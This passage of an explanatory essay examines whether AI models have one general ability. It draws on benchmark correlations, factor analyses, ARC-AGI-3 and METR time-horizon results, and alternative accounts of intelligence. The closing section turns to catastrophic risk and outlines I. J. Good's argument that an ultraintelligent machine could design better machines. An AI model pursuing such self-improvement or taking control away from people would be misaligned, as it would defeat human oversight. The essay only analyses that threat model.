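Sudden leaps on a single benchmark, like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, are also hard to interpret. In the deep world, Epoch's S-shaped curve predicts them, because scores stay near zero until a model's general ability approaches the benchmark's difficulty and then climb fast. In the contingent world, Astra's leap may have come from training on similar games.

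Whether models have one deep ability matters most for tasks that nobody is training them to do. If they do have one, they will improve at those tasks along with the rest. If they don't, they will lag at those tasks, and progress will stay broad only as long as developers can afford to work on everything at once.

### When size or a test's flaws pass for ability

So far we have assumed that the columns of the table measure maths, coding and so on. Whether they do is a question of construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns explains that tests of the same ability should agree with one another, and agree less with tests of other abilities. If scores on a maths benchmark predict history scores as well as they predict scores on another maths benchmark, it is hard to argue that the benchmark measures maths in particular.

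AI benchmarks meet only part of this standard by a clear margin. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlation is higher within categories, as the standard requires, but the difference is small.

Kearns tested whether model size explains some of this agreement, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets covered skills as different as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap. A general factor accounted for 72% of the variance the sets shared. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Larger models tend to do better at both sarcasm and object tracking, so the two scores correlate even if the skills have nothing else in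 common. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

This shows that size matters, but not that the general factor is an illusion. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in the factor, and most of the correlation remained after removing its effect. Larger models might also score higher because they have more of some general ability, in which case removing the effect of size removes part of that ability too. Kearns's best evidence is that the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, in an analysis that allowed for size and for the way scores flatten near the top and bottom of a test. But it split in almost the same way when Kearns allowed only for the flattening, and a similar adjustment made the general factor stronger in Zhu's data. The sample also provides less independent evidence than its size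 suggests, because most of the models on that leaderboard are adaptations of a few others.

Flaws in the tests can pass for ability as well. A model may have seen the questions during training, or the answer key may be wrong. If a flaw affects many benchmarks in the same way, it can even look like a general ability. A model that is bad at choosing between lettered options, for instance, will lose points on every multiple-choice test, whatever the subject. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same text puzzles in two formats:

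| Model | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 61% |

GPT-5 came last of the three in one format and first in the other. A researcher who used only one format could easily mistake skill with that format for skill at reasoning. Principal component analysis, the method in the four-model example, can't separate the two kinds of skill because it treats all variation in scores as meaningful. Factor analysis can remove the effect of a quirk in one benchmark, but not of a quirk that all benchmarks share.

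Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work, such as the professional tasks in GDPval and a test of customer service in banking, measure anything that a general score misses. The work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. A single average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in the work scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement held for the statistical methods that predicted best, but with other methods the single average predicted better. The same three factors also helped to predict the academic benchmarks, so the small gain is not evidence of a separate ability for work. The results also don't show how well a model would do in an actual job, because Zhu compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks.

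### What the unity assumption gets right

A general score can still be useful for prediction despite these problems. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to more than 100,000 questions from 163 tasks. They then predicted how a model would do on 112 tasks from its answers to 16 well-chosen questions from other tasks. Their predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. If the skills behind these tasks were unrelated, 16 answers would be of little help in predicting results on 112 other tasks.

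The best predictions came from a formula with a general factor and several narrower ones, which beat a formula with a single ability. The tasks were new only to the model being tested. Krumdick and colleagues could use 55 other models' results on them to work out which questions went together, so their method can't predict performance on a task that no model has tried.

General scores also largely agree across different collections of tests. *Messier* (2026) describes a large set of AI agent results with a different mix of benchmarks from Epoch's index. A one-ability formula fitted to that set ranked 74 models much as Epoch does, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. The capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons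 (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

The unity assumption is therefore partly right, which its critics can easily miss. A model that is clearly better than another on a few varied benchmarks will probably be better on most of the rest, so today's models are not collections of unrelated tricks, at least on the kinds of task that benchmarks cover. This pattern holds whether the cause is one deep ability, a larger network or a bigger budget. A new model's general score is a good first guess at how well it will do on a familiar kind of task that nobody has yet tested it on.

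## Can people and AI systems be ranked on one scale?

A general score that works well for comparing AI models works less well for ranking people alongside them, because people and models find different things hard. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. People who had or were working towards PhDs in other subjects got 22% right, slightly worse than guessing, according to figures collected by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that about 500 members of the public tried the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and could solve all of them. Until September 2026, the leading AI models did well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on ARC-AGI-3.

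| | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 100% |
| AI models | 95% | 0.4% |

The rows combine different groups. The 100% means that people could solve every game, not that any one person solved them all. The 95% is the best score by any model in the Lab's data, and the 0.4% is GPT-5.5's score when ARC Prize tested it in the spring. This hardly matters, because the gaps are so wide that even someone who solved one game in twenty would score far higher than GPT-5.5.

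Suppose a single number, C, determines how well anyone does on both tests, and a higher C never lowers a score. Whichever group has the higher C should then do at least as well as the other on both tests. But the models do better on the science questions, and people do better on the games. Changing a test's difficulty would move both groups' scores in the same direction without changing which group does better. Epoch's index, which gives each test-taker one C, therefore can't produce both columns of the table.

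The Lab had earlier put people and models on a single axis in the style of Epoch's index, but only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. A smaller reversal occurs between AI models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering index.

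### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the Lab published an analysis that gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. It predicts a score on a benchmark roughly as follows:

score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from pure guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and each a is how heavily the benchmark relies on that ability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses.

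Two abilities are enough to produce the reversal. Suppose a person's ability is 2 for puzzles and −2 for science, a model's is −2 for puzzles and 2 for science, and each test depends on only one ability, with a = 1 and d = 0. The person scores 88% on the puzzles and the model 12%. On the science questions, where guessing earns 25%, the person scores 34% and the model 91%.

The Lab included nine tiers of people among the test-takers, from the average person up to committees of experts. It named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

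| Axis | Typical benchmarks | The best AI models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, hard mathematics | Above all nine human tiers |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with a skilled generalist |
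| Legacy question-answering | Older tests of reading and knowledge | Unknown, because nobody had run them on the tests that define this axis |

Every model since 2023 is above the human tiers on the science axis, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. The Lab thinks this reflects how much the models can recall across a whole field more than skill at research. On one chemistry benchmark, people with PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

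The Lab also estimated how well each version of its analysis would predict unseen scores, measured by the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual scores. Four axes did better than one by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, but better than three by only 191 points. The evidence against a single axis is therefore much stronger than the evidence for these particular four.

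The data are very limited. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Some of the human scores come from only a few people. The average person's score of 99.9% on one visual test comes from three volunteers, and the "skilled generalist" score on a set of competition mathematics problems comes from one computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics.

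With so little data, repeated runs settled on different axes until the Lab added assumptions. It nudged each new release in a model family above the one before, and it required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability. This requirement applies the human-template assumption to people. It is reasonable on average, since people's abilities tend to go together, but none of the experts' scores in the Lab's data comes from the visual puzzles that define the fluid intelligence axis. The experts' lead over AI on that axis rests largely on the assumption that they do at least as well as the science and engineering graduates who scored 98% on the first ARC puzzles.

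Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs fitted the scores equally well but placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but were about to pass every human tier at agentic work. The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. The Lab tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. The four axes are therefore a poor guide to jobs where one weakness spoils the result.

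### The puzzle gap closes

Within days of the Lab's analysis, GPT-6 Astra overtook the median person at ARC-AGI-3. With OpenAI's preferred harness, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, even once models could solve the games.

By December the scores were higher still. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives results for three newer models on ARC-AGI-3:

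| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the older ARC-AGI-2, where the average human test-taker gets 60%, a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. The previous year's winner scored 24%. A tiny network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36% on the public leaderboard. It would presumably fail at graduate science, so doing well on these puzzles doesn't require broad ability.

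Some of the original gap came from how people tested the models. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple two-dimensional games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol did better with settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

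The harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning setting does. Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness and reasoning set to "none", far more than with the standard harness and reasoning set to maximum. People take the test with their memories intact, so the provider's harness is arguably the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it puts every company's models under the same conditions.

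Models' weak spots have since changed. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A table comparing people and models on open mathematics problems and on designing evaluations would now show the same reversal as the one for science questions and puzzle games.

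### Order, interval and ratio scales

People who agree on the order of a set of systems can still disagree about how far apart the systems are, and so about how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure can settle this disagreement. The argument depends on how much information a scale carries.

An ordinal scale, such as finishing positions in a race, shows only who is ahead. The winner may have finished a second ahead or an hour ahead. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps are equal amounts, so a rise from 10° to 20° is the same increase as a rise from 20° to 30°. But 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, time or temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

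Anyone who claims that progress is speeding up is comparing the size of one gain with the size of another, which takes at least an interval scale. Four imaginary models, released a year apart, show the difficulty:

| Model | Longest task it can do | Doublings since the first model | Share of an office's tasks that are no longer than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 0 | 40% |
| B | 2 hours | 1 | 70% |
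| C | 4 hours | 2 | 85% |
| D | 8 hours | 3 | 92% |

Progress speeds up when measured in hours (gains of 1, 2 and 4), is steady in doublings, and slows down in the share of tasks (gains of 30, 15 and 7 percentage points). All three columns are correct and put the models in the same order. Anyone who says that the models' *capability* is accelerating has to explain why the hours column measures capability and the other two don't.

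### Is AI progress speeding up?

Benchmark scores alone don't show whether people and AI systems can be ranked on one scale. A model that goes from 10% to 20% has doubled its score but not necessarily its ability, just as a student who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't necessarily 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. The value of each extra point also depends on the task. Lewis notes that an autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfect, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs on a tiny fraction of its attempts could be transformative.

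Epoch's index looks more like an interval scale, but the size of its intervals depends on the curve used to turn capability into scores. With Epoch's S-shaped curve, a rise from 50% to 88% on a typical benchmark and a rise from 88% to 98% each count as about two units. With a straight line, the second rise would count for only about a quarter as much as the first. The two fit the data about equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

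Lewis accepts that swapping curves would leave the shape of Epoch's chart much the same, and worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. The index shows an acceleration in mid-2024, when reasoning models were arriving. Around the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, on which a small difference in ability makes a larger difference in score. Progress may therefore seem to have sped up partly because the tests increasingly measured what the models were good at. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the same data would fit a real acceleration.

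METR's time horizons look more promising because time is a ratio scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. To estimate it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve of success against task length. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained with clear criteria for success, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours.

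*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon was growing exponentially, but capability may not have been. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, that one update added more capability than all of AI's history up to Opus 4.5. If capability is instead measured in doublings of the horizon, the update added 1.3, compared with about 8 for the rise from one minute to 293.

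Lewis suggests that the exponential rise in models' time horizons may have more to do with people than with AI. As tasks get steadily harder, the time a person needs may grow exponentially, so steady progress by models would produce an exponential rise in their horizons. That time also depends on who does the task. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers at some tasks taken from the engineers' daily work. If METR timed every task with people ten times as fast, every horizon would be a tenth as long. At the current pace, models would reach any given horizon about a year later, but the doubling time would stay the same.

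The figures for individual models are also quite uncertain. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon would be about 25% lower, because the fitted curve would be steeper and cross the 50% line sooner. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that errors in the human times may have inflated the best models' horizons. Correcting these errors might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

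It is still meaningful to ask whether the doubling time has shortened, because the question concerns a named quantity. But METR has had trouble measuring that quantity for the strongest models. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, then added longer tasks for its November update. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

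### Comparisons that need no common scale

We can always compare two systems on a named task under stated conditions. For instance, anyone with access to the games can check whether Astra needs fewer actions than the median person to finish a given level with a given harness. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and showing how much models have improved by putting samples of their work side by side.

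Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because people already measure economic value in money. But trends in these measures can be unreliable. A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that if Anthropic's revenue kept following its trend, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years. Economic measures can also diverge from test results. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies found effects on software engineers' productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

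If one system is at least as good as another on everything that matters and better on something, as GPT-5 was against GPT-4, it ranks higher whatever units or weights we use. But many pairs can't be ranked this way. If two evenly matched systems had unrelated abilities, one of them would beat the other on both of two abilities half the time, but on all ten of ten abilities only once in 512 comparisons. AI models' abilities tend to rise together, so a new model often beats an old one on every ability. The pattern of strengths people share is only loosely related to the one language models share, so one should beat the other on everything less often when comparing a person with a model.

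The ranking also depends on which abilities matter. For someone who only needs answers to graduate science questions, the best models outrank nearly everyone. METR also needs people who can design a useful evaluation, and for that purpose neither its staff nor the models are better at everything.

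## What other accounts of intelligence are there?

Anyone who gives up the folk theory loses a quick way of guessing what an untested system will do. A model might prove theorems better than any mathematician but never have run a laboratory, which involves choosing experiments, keeping the equipment working, noticing that a sample has gone bad and getting on with the technicians. Someone who makes the unity assumption will expect the model to do all of this well. The other accounts of intelligence lead to different expectations, except for one that, taken strictly, gives no basis for expecting anything.

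### Many goals and no total score

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and every system is narrow in some ways, including people, since few of our plans would work in the deep sea or in midair.

This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but without the formula, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any weighting of goals and environments would be arbitrary.

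Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish familiar intelligence from strange intelligence. A system's intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what the system does or in the mechanisms it uses. The Turing test checks only for familiar behavior, and only in conversation. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they consider AI's the strangest we have met so far, though a strange intelligence isn't necessarily low.

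The human-template assumption is more reasonable for a machine whose inner workings resemble ours, such as the copied brain Kurzweil expected, than for a chatbot that only talks like a chemist.

On this account, the model's proofs justify neither confidence nor pessimism about how it would perform in the laboratory. We should expect an odd mixture of results. The model might design an experiment that nobody had thought of and then overlook a freezer that has been warm all night. A director considering the model should test for such oversights, even though they wouldn't bother to when hiring a scientist.

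Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer no way to tell which other tasks a given result is informative about. They say that a single score loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Among AI models, benchmark scores correlate strongly, so a general score is a better first guess of how a model will perform than their account suggests, at least on tasks that resemble benchmarks, which much laboratory work does not.

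### Ants, octopuses and the emptiness objection

Pluralists go further and tie each capacity to a particular body and setting. A desert ant that has walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north can head straight back to its nest, 50 metres away. Pluralists see this skill as part of the ant's way of life, not as a small amount of a general ability to plan routes.

The octopus raises a different difficulty because much of its neural processing takes place in its arms, which act partly on their own, so it isn't obvious what exactly has the intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues give the realist's answer, that the whole animal carries out one computation that happens to be spread over several places. The pluralist replies that separating the computation from the body assumes what is in dispute.

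The same difficulty arises with AI, as it did with Astra's harness. In a laboratory, the system might be the model alone, or the model with its robots, software and technicians. Pluralists are right that testing the model alone may reveal little about the larger system.

Oldenburg and colleagues point out a serious problem with their own view. If intelligence is any cognitive strategy that suits its environment, every species that has survived is intelligent, and, as they put it, "A concept that applies to everything explains nothing". They suggest looking instead at properties such as how efficient a system is in its environment, how innovative it is compared with others, or how dangerous it is to other agents. These properties are relational. A cat is dangerous to mice but not to cows, so we can't say whether it is dangerous without saying to whom.

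This keeps something useful, but only by relaxing the ban on comparison. To judge whether a system is dangerous to people, we have to predict what it can do in our world, which means relating its abilities to tasks we understand. Oldenburg and colleagues recognize this problem and ask how anyone could tell whether a machine will become dangerous without metrics that make sense to us.

A strict pluralist can't say how a model will perform in the laboratory until someone tries it there. This view is hard to reconcile with the work of Krumdick and colleagues, who successfully predicted a model's results on many tasks from a few answers on others. A pluralist could reply that those tasks all came from benchmarks, so the setting hardly changed. If so, predictions should get worse as the setting changes. Researchers can test this, but doing so requires comparing performance across settings.

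### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace the single score with a capability profile and describe tasks in the same terms. Their method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", and *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026. It works like this:

1. Rate each test question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, and five are for knowledge of different fields. The other two are for how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.
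2. Give the model the questions.
3. For each scale, calculate how often the model succeeds at each level, leaving out questions that have a higher rating on any other scale.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to these success rates. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

In one well-known puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Putting ten simple sums into one question makes it longer but does not raise its quantitative demand. Similarly, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi greatly increases the number of moves but makes each move only a little harder to work out, if at all.

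Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In a sample that five people also rated, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the people's consensus. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an estimated ability level of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science, and it correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average score below 40% but leave its ability level at 4.3. The level also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The ADeLe Team contrasts this with Epoch's index and factor analysis, whose results can shift whenever new models are added.

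The profile can also resolve some disputes. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that studies disagreed about whether AI can reason partly because their tests demanded very different levels of reasoning. A model whose logical reasoning is at level 4 will usually pass a test that demands level 2 and fail one that demands level 5.

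Suppose the laboratory's first job for the imaginary model is to work out, from written records, why a batch of cells died. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Scale | What the job demands | The model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 4 | 5 |
| Picking out relevant information | 4 | 5 |
| Knowing what one doesn't know | 4 | 2 |
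| Spatial and physical reasoning | 3 | 2 |

The model will probably fail, for the reasons shown in the table. It is likely to settle on a cause too confidently and to misjudge how the equipment was arranged, and its great strength in logic doesn't help with either. The model's proofs could supply only part of this profile, so someone would first have to test its other abilities.

Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions by training a simple statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program used the 18 ratings and the guessing figure to estimate its model's chance of answering a question correctly. They compared the programs with a language model they had fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the question's text.

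The score is how often the predictor gave a randomly chosen question that the model got right a higher chance of being answered correctly than a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

| What was new to the predictor | Using the ratings | Using the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
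| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings had no advantage on familiar tasks but a clear one on new benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. A third predictor, based on the average meaning of a question's words, scored 0.48 on new benchmarks. The probabilities from the ratings differed from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average. Training the program took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes using the same ratings to estimate risk before a model answers.

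The score for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, was only 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which matters more now because the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1. The first version of ADeLe also covers only text and leaves out navigation and robotics, so it could assess how well a model reads a laboratory notebook but not how well it handles a pipette.

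Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities as lying on a ratio scale, on which level 4 would be twice level 2. Their prediction results can't confirm this, because the prediction program checks only whether a rating is above or below certain cut-offs. It would predict equally well if the levels were 0, 1, 10, 11, 50 and 500.

The results also don't show that a mind has 18 separate abilities. Six of the 19 figures predicted almost as well as the full set, and the ADeLe Team says the initial choice of scales matters little as long as the predictions work. That is sensible, but people may still not notice that a demand is missing from the list until it causes a failure.

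### Breadth without an underlying trait

The three researchers who described realism and pluralism have also proposed doing without intelligence altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would measure generality instead, which they define as a model's average performance across a range of tasks. In symbols,

E(M) = Σ q(t) · f(M, t)  (summed over every task t)

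where f(M, t) is how well model M does task t, from 0 to 1, and q(t) is the share of all tasks that are of type t. Nothing in the formula stands for an ability inside the model.

In one thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for good average performance at all three. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the three sports make incompatible demands on the design.

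Dhar and colleagues conclude that we can pursue breadth without believing in a fixed set of important tasks or a hidden trait. They are right, but the story doesn't prove it, because they stipulate how each robot turns out. They also write that the first robot learns something that transfers flexibly across all three sports, which sounds like the athletic intelligence the third engineer was looking for.

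Their reply to people who think intelligence is real is more convincing. Like Thomson, they point out that scores can correlate because tests make overlapping demands, even if no single trait explains them. They also found that the models that do well on the ARC puzzles aren't always the ones people prefer to use.

This approach relies on random sampling to make predictions, and using four times as many tasks halves the typical error. In Dhar and colleagues' formula, the error also shrinks towards zero as each task gets more questions. That is wrong when tasks differ, because even a million questions about proofs wouldn't show how well a model runs experiments.

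An accurate average can hide a complete failure on some tasks. If 90% of the tasks are mathematical and 10% are laboratory work, a model that scores 95% on the mathematics and zero on the laboratory work averages 85.5%. If none of the tasks involve laboratory work, a tester can't use the average to predict how the model would do in a laboratory. And if an account of intelligence leaves out abilities, a tester can't use it to explain the zero or guess which other tasks the model might fail.

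Equal averages can hide different patterns, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, based on how tightly a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. A model that does every easy task and no hard ones counts as more general than one that does some tasks at every level. But by their formula, a model that does everything up to difficulty 10 is only about a third as general as one that does everything up to difficulty 5, although the first model can do all the same tasks and more. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models with about the same total success.

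It also repeats the single-scale assumption, because it needs one scale of difficulty for all tasks. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources a task takes to solve, but those resources depend on the solver. A new theorem may take our model an hour and a mathematician ten years, while the mathematician could find a leaking valve in seconds.

### From a mind to a system in use

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They think debates about AI wrongly start by comparing these models to intelligent agents, such as people and other animals, which perceive and act on a changing world, revise their understanding of it and form new goals. The market price of copper condenses many facts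 about who makes it and who wants it, and a language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on this work, calls it a category error to treat such models as if they were on their way to becoming self-motivated agents.

Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. In the laboratory, our model should therefore be more accurate about standard procedures than about a fault found only in one old centrifuge.

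The model's proofs are harder to explain this way, since a new theorem is not in the training data. Models may still do better on familiar problems than on new ones, as OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of its open problems, far below what models achieve on textbook exercises. Farrell and colleagues also thought that models might find patterns in human knowledge that no person had noticed. But they based their prediction on how models are built to reproduce the probabilities of text and images. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, so whether anyone can check the answers may be a better guide to a model's strengths than how familiar the situation is.

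Farrell and colleagues leave room for future systems that are more like agents, though in early 2025 they thought these were very far from human capacities. The best models can now finish week-long tasks. This makes the comparison with a library catalogue less helpful in deciding what to let a model do, even though finishing long tasks isn't the same as forming new goals.

The account is most useful for questions that no test of a single model can answer, such as whether laboratories that all consult the same model will all run the same experiments. Farrell and colleagues recall Max Weber's worry that bureaucracy would make society uniform, and note that societies developed institutions such as peer review and libel law to limit the harm from earlier technologies.

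Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already proposed a different way to move the discussion away from minds. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that even abstract theories of AI put intelligence in a "mind-shaped slot", where it guides one agent's decisions. He focuses instead on services, the tasks that AI systems perform for people, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft. On this view, general intelligence is the capacity to develop whatever new service people need, and no single system has to possess it. In a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler says that "comprehensive" plays the same role in his framework as "general" does in AGI.

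Drexler points out several differences between organisms and engineered systems. An animal learns from its own experience, needs general life skills and can pass on knowledge only by teaching or example. Developers can train a system on data pooled from many sources, build it for one job and copy it exactly. The finished system doesn't have to be able to learn, because the learning can happen during development. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, by contrast, makes the system's own speed of learning the measure.

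On Drexler's account, we should ask whether developers could run the laboratory by combining services for planning, robot control, data analysis and safety checks, with people supervising, and how quickly they could build whatever was missing, rather than whether the theorem-prover could run it. The proofs are relevant only if one of these services needs mathematics. Predictions then depend on the developers as well as the model, which is realistic but doesn't much help someone who has to judge a particular model today.

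Drexler presents the framework partly as a description of AI development and partly as advice to build systems with limited tasks, because he thinks such systems are safer. The description has held up only in part. He expected that services such as translation and theorem proving would run on substantially distinct systems, or at least easily could. In 2026 the same model often does both. Drexler could reply that one model with different tools still provides separate services. But a translation service built on such a model may also be able to write software, so its assigned task no longer shows the limits of what it can do.

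### Choosing the next test

Suppose the laboratory's director has a month to decide whether to use the model. The accounts differ in which tests they recommend and in what they predict beforehand:

| Account | What to test next | Prediction before any trial in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Many goals, no total score | A wide mix of jobs, including easy ones | Strange failures, but not which ones |
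| Strict pluralism | This model in this laboratory | None |
| ADeLe | Questions that cover the job's demands | A chance of success for each written task |
| Generality | A random sample of the laboratory's jobs | None, unless earlier tests included such jobs |
| Cultural technology | Rare faults that nobody has written about | Better at common procedures than at rare faults |
| Services | The whole system, with its tools and people | Depends on what developers can add |

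Strict pluralism is the weakest of these accounts, because anyone choosing a test has to believe that some results are more relevant to the job than others. A pluralist can recommend a trial in the laboratory itself, but a failed trial could ruin months of work, and the director wants some idea of the outcome beforehand. A milder pluralism, in which performance depends on the setting and comparisons across settings need evidence, avoids this problem and is probably correct.

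Of these approaches, only ADeLe has a measured record of predicting success on particular new tasks. Krumdick and colleagues' method also predicts well, but it needs other models' results on the same tasks, whereas ADeLe needs only ratings of what the tasks demand. It is less clear how much ADeLe's 18 scales improve on a single scale. The ADeLe Team says that a single scale predicts less well, but the main comparison was with predictors that used the text of the questions, so it doesn't show how large the difference is.

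The director can combine several of these methods without settling what intelligence is. She could draw 100 jobs at random from the laboratory's records, rate their demands, and write down the predicted result of each before the model attempts it under supervision. If the predictions for the first 50 are accurate, she has some reason to trust predictions for similar jobs. If the model keeps failing at jobs it was predicted to do easily, the ratings are probably missing something the laboratory requires.

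## Does the case for catastrophic risk need a single general intelligence?

A laboratory director can try out a model under supervision before relying on it. Nobody can safely do that with an AI that might take control away from people, so warnings about catastrophe depend much more on argument. Many of these arguments mention superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that an explosion requires a single quantity that grows. They are right, but that quantity doesn't have to be intelligence.

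### One ability that improves itself

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
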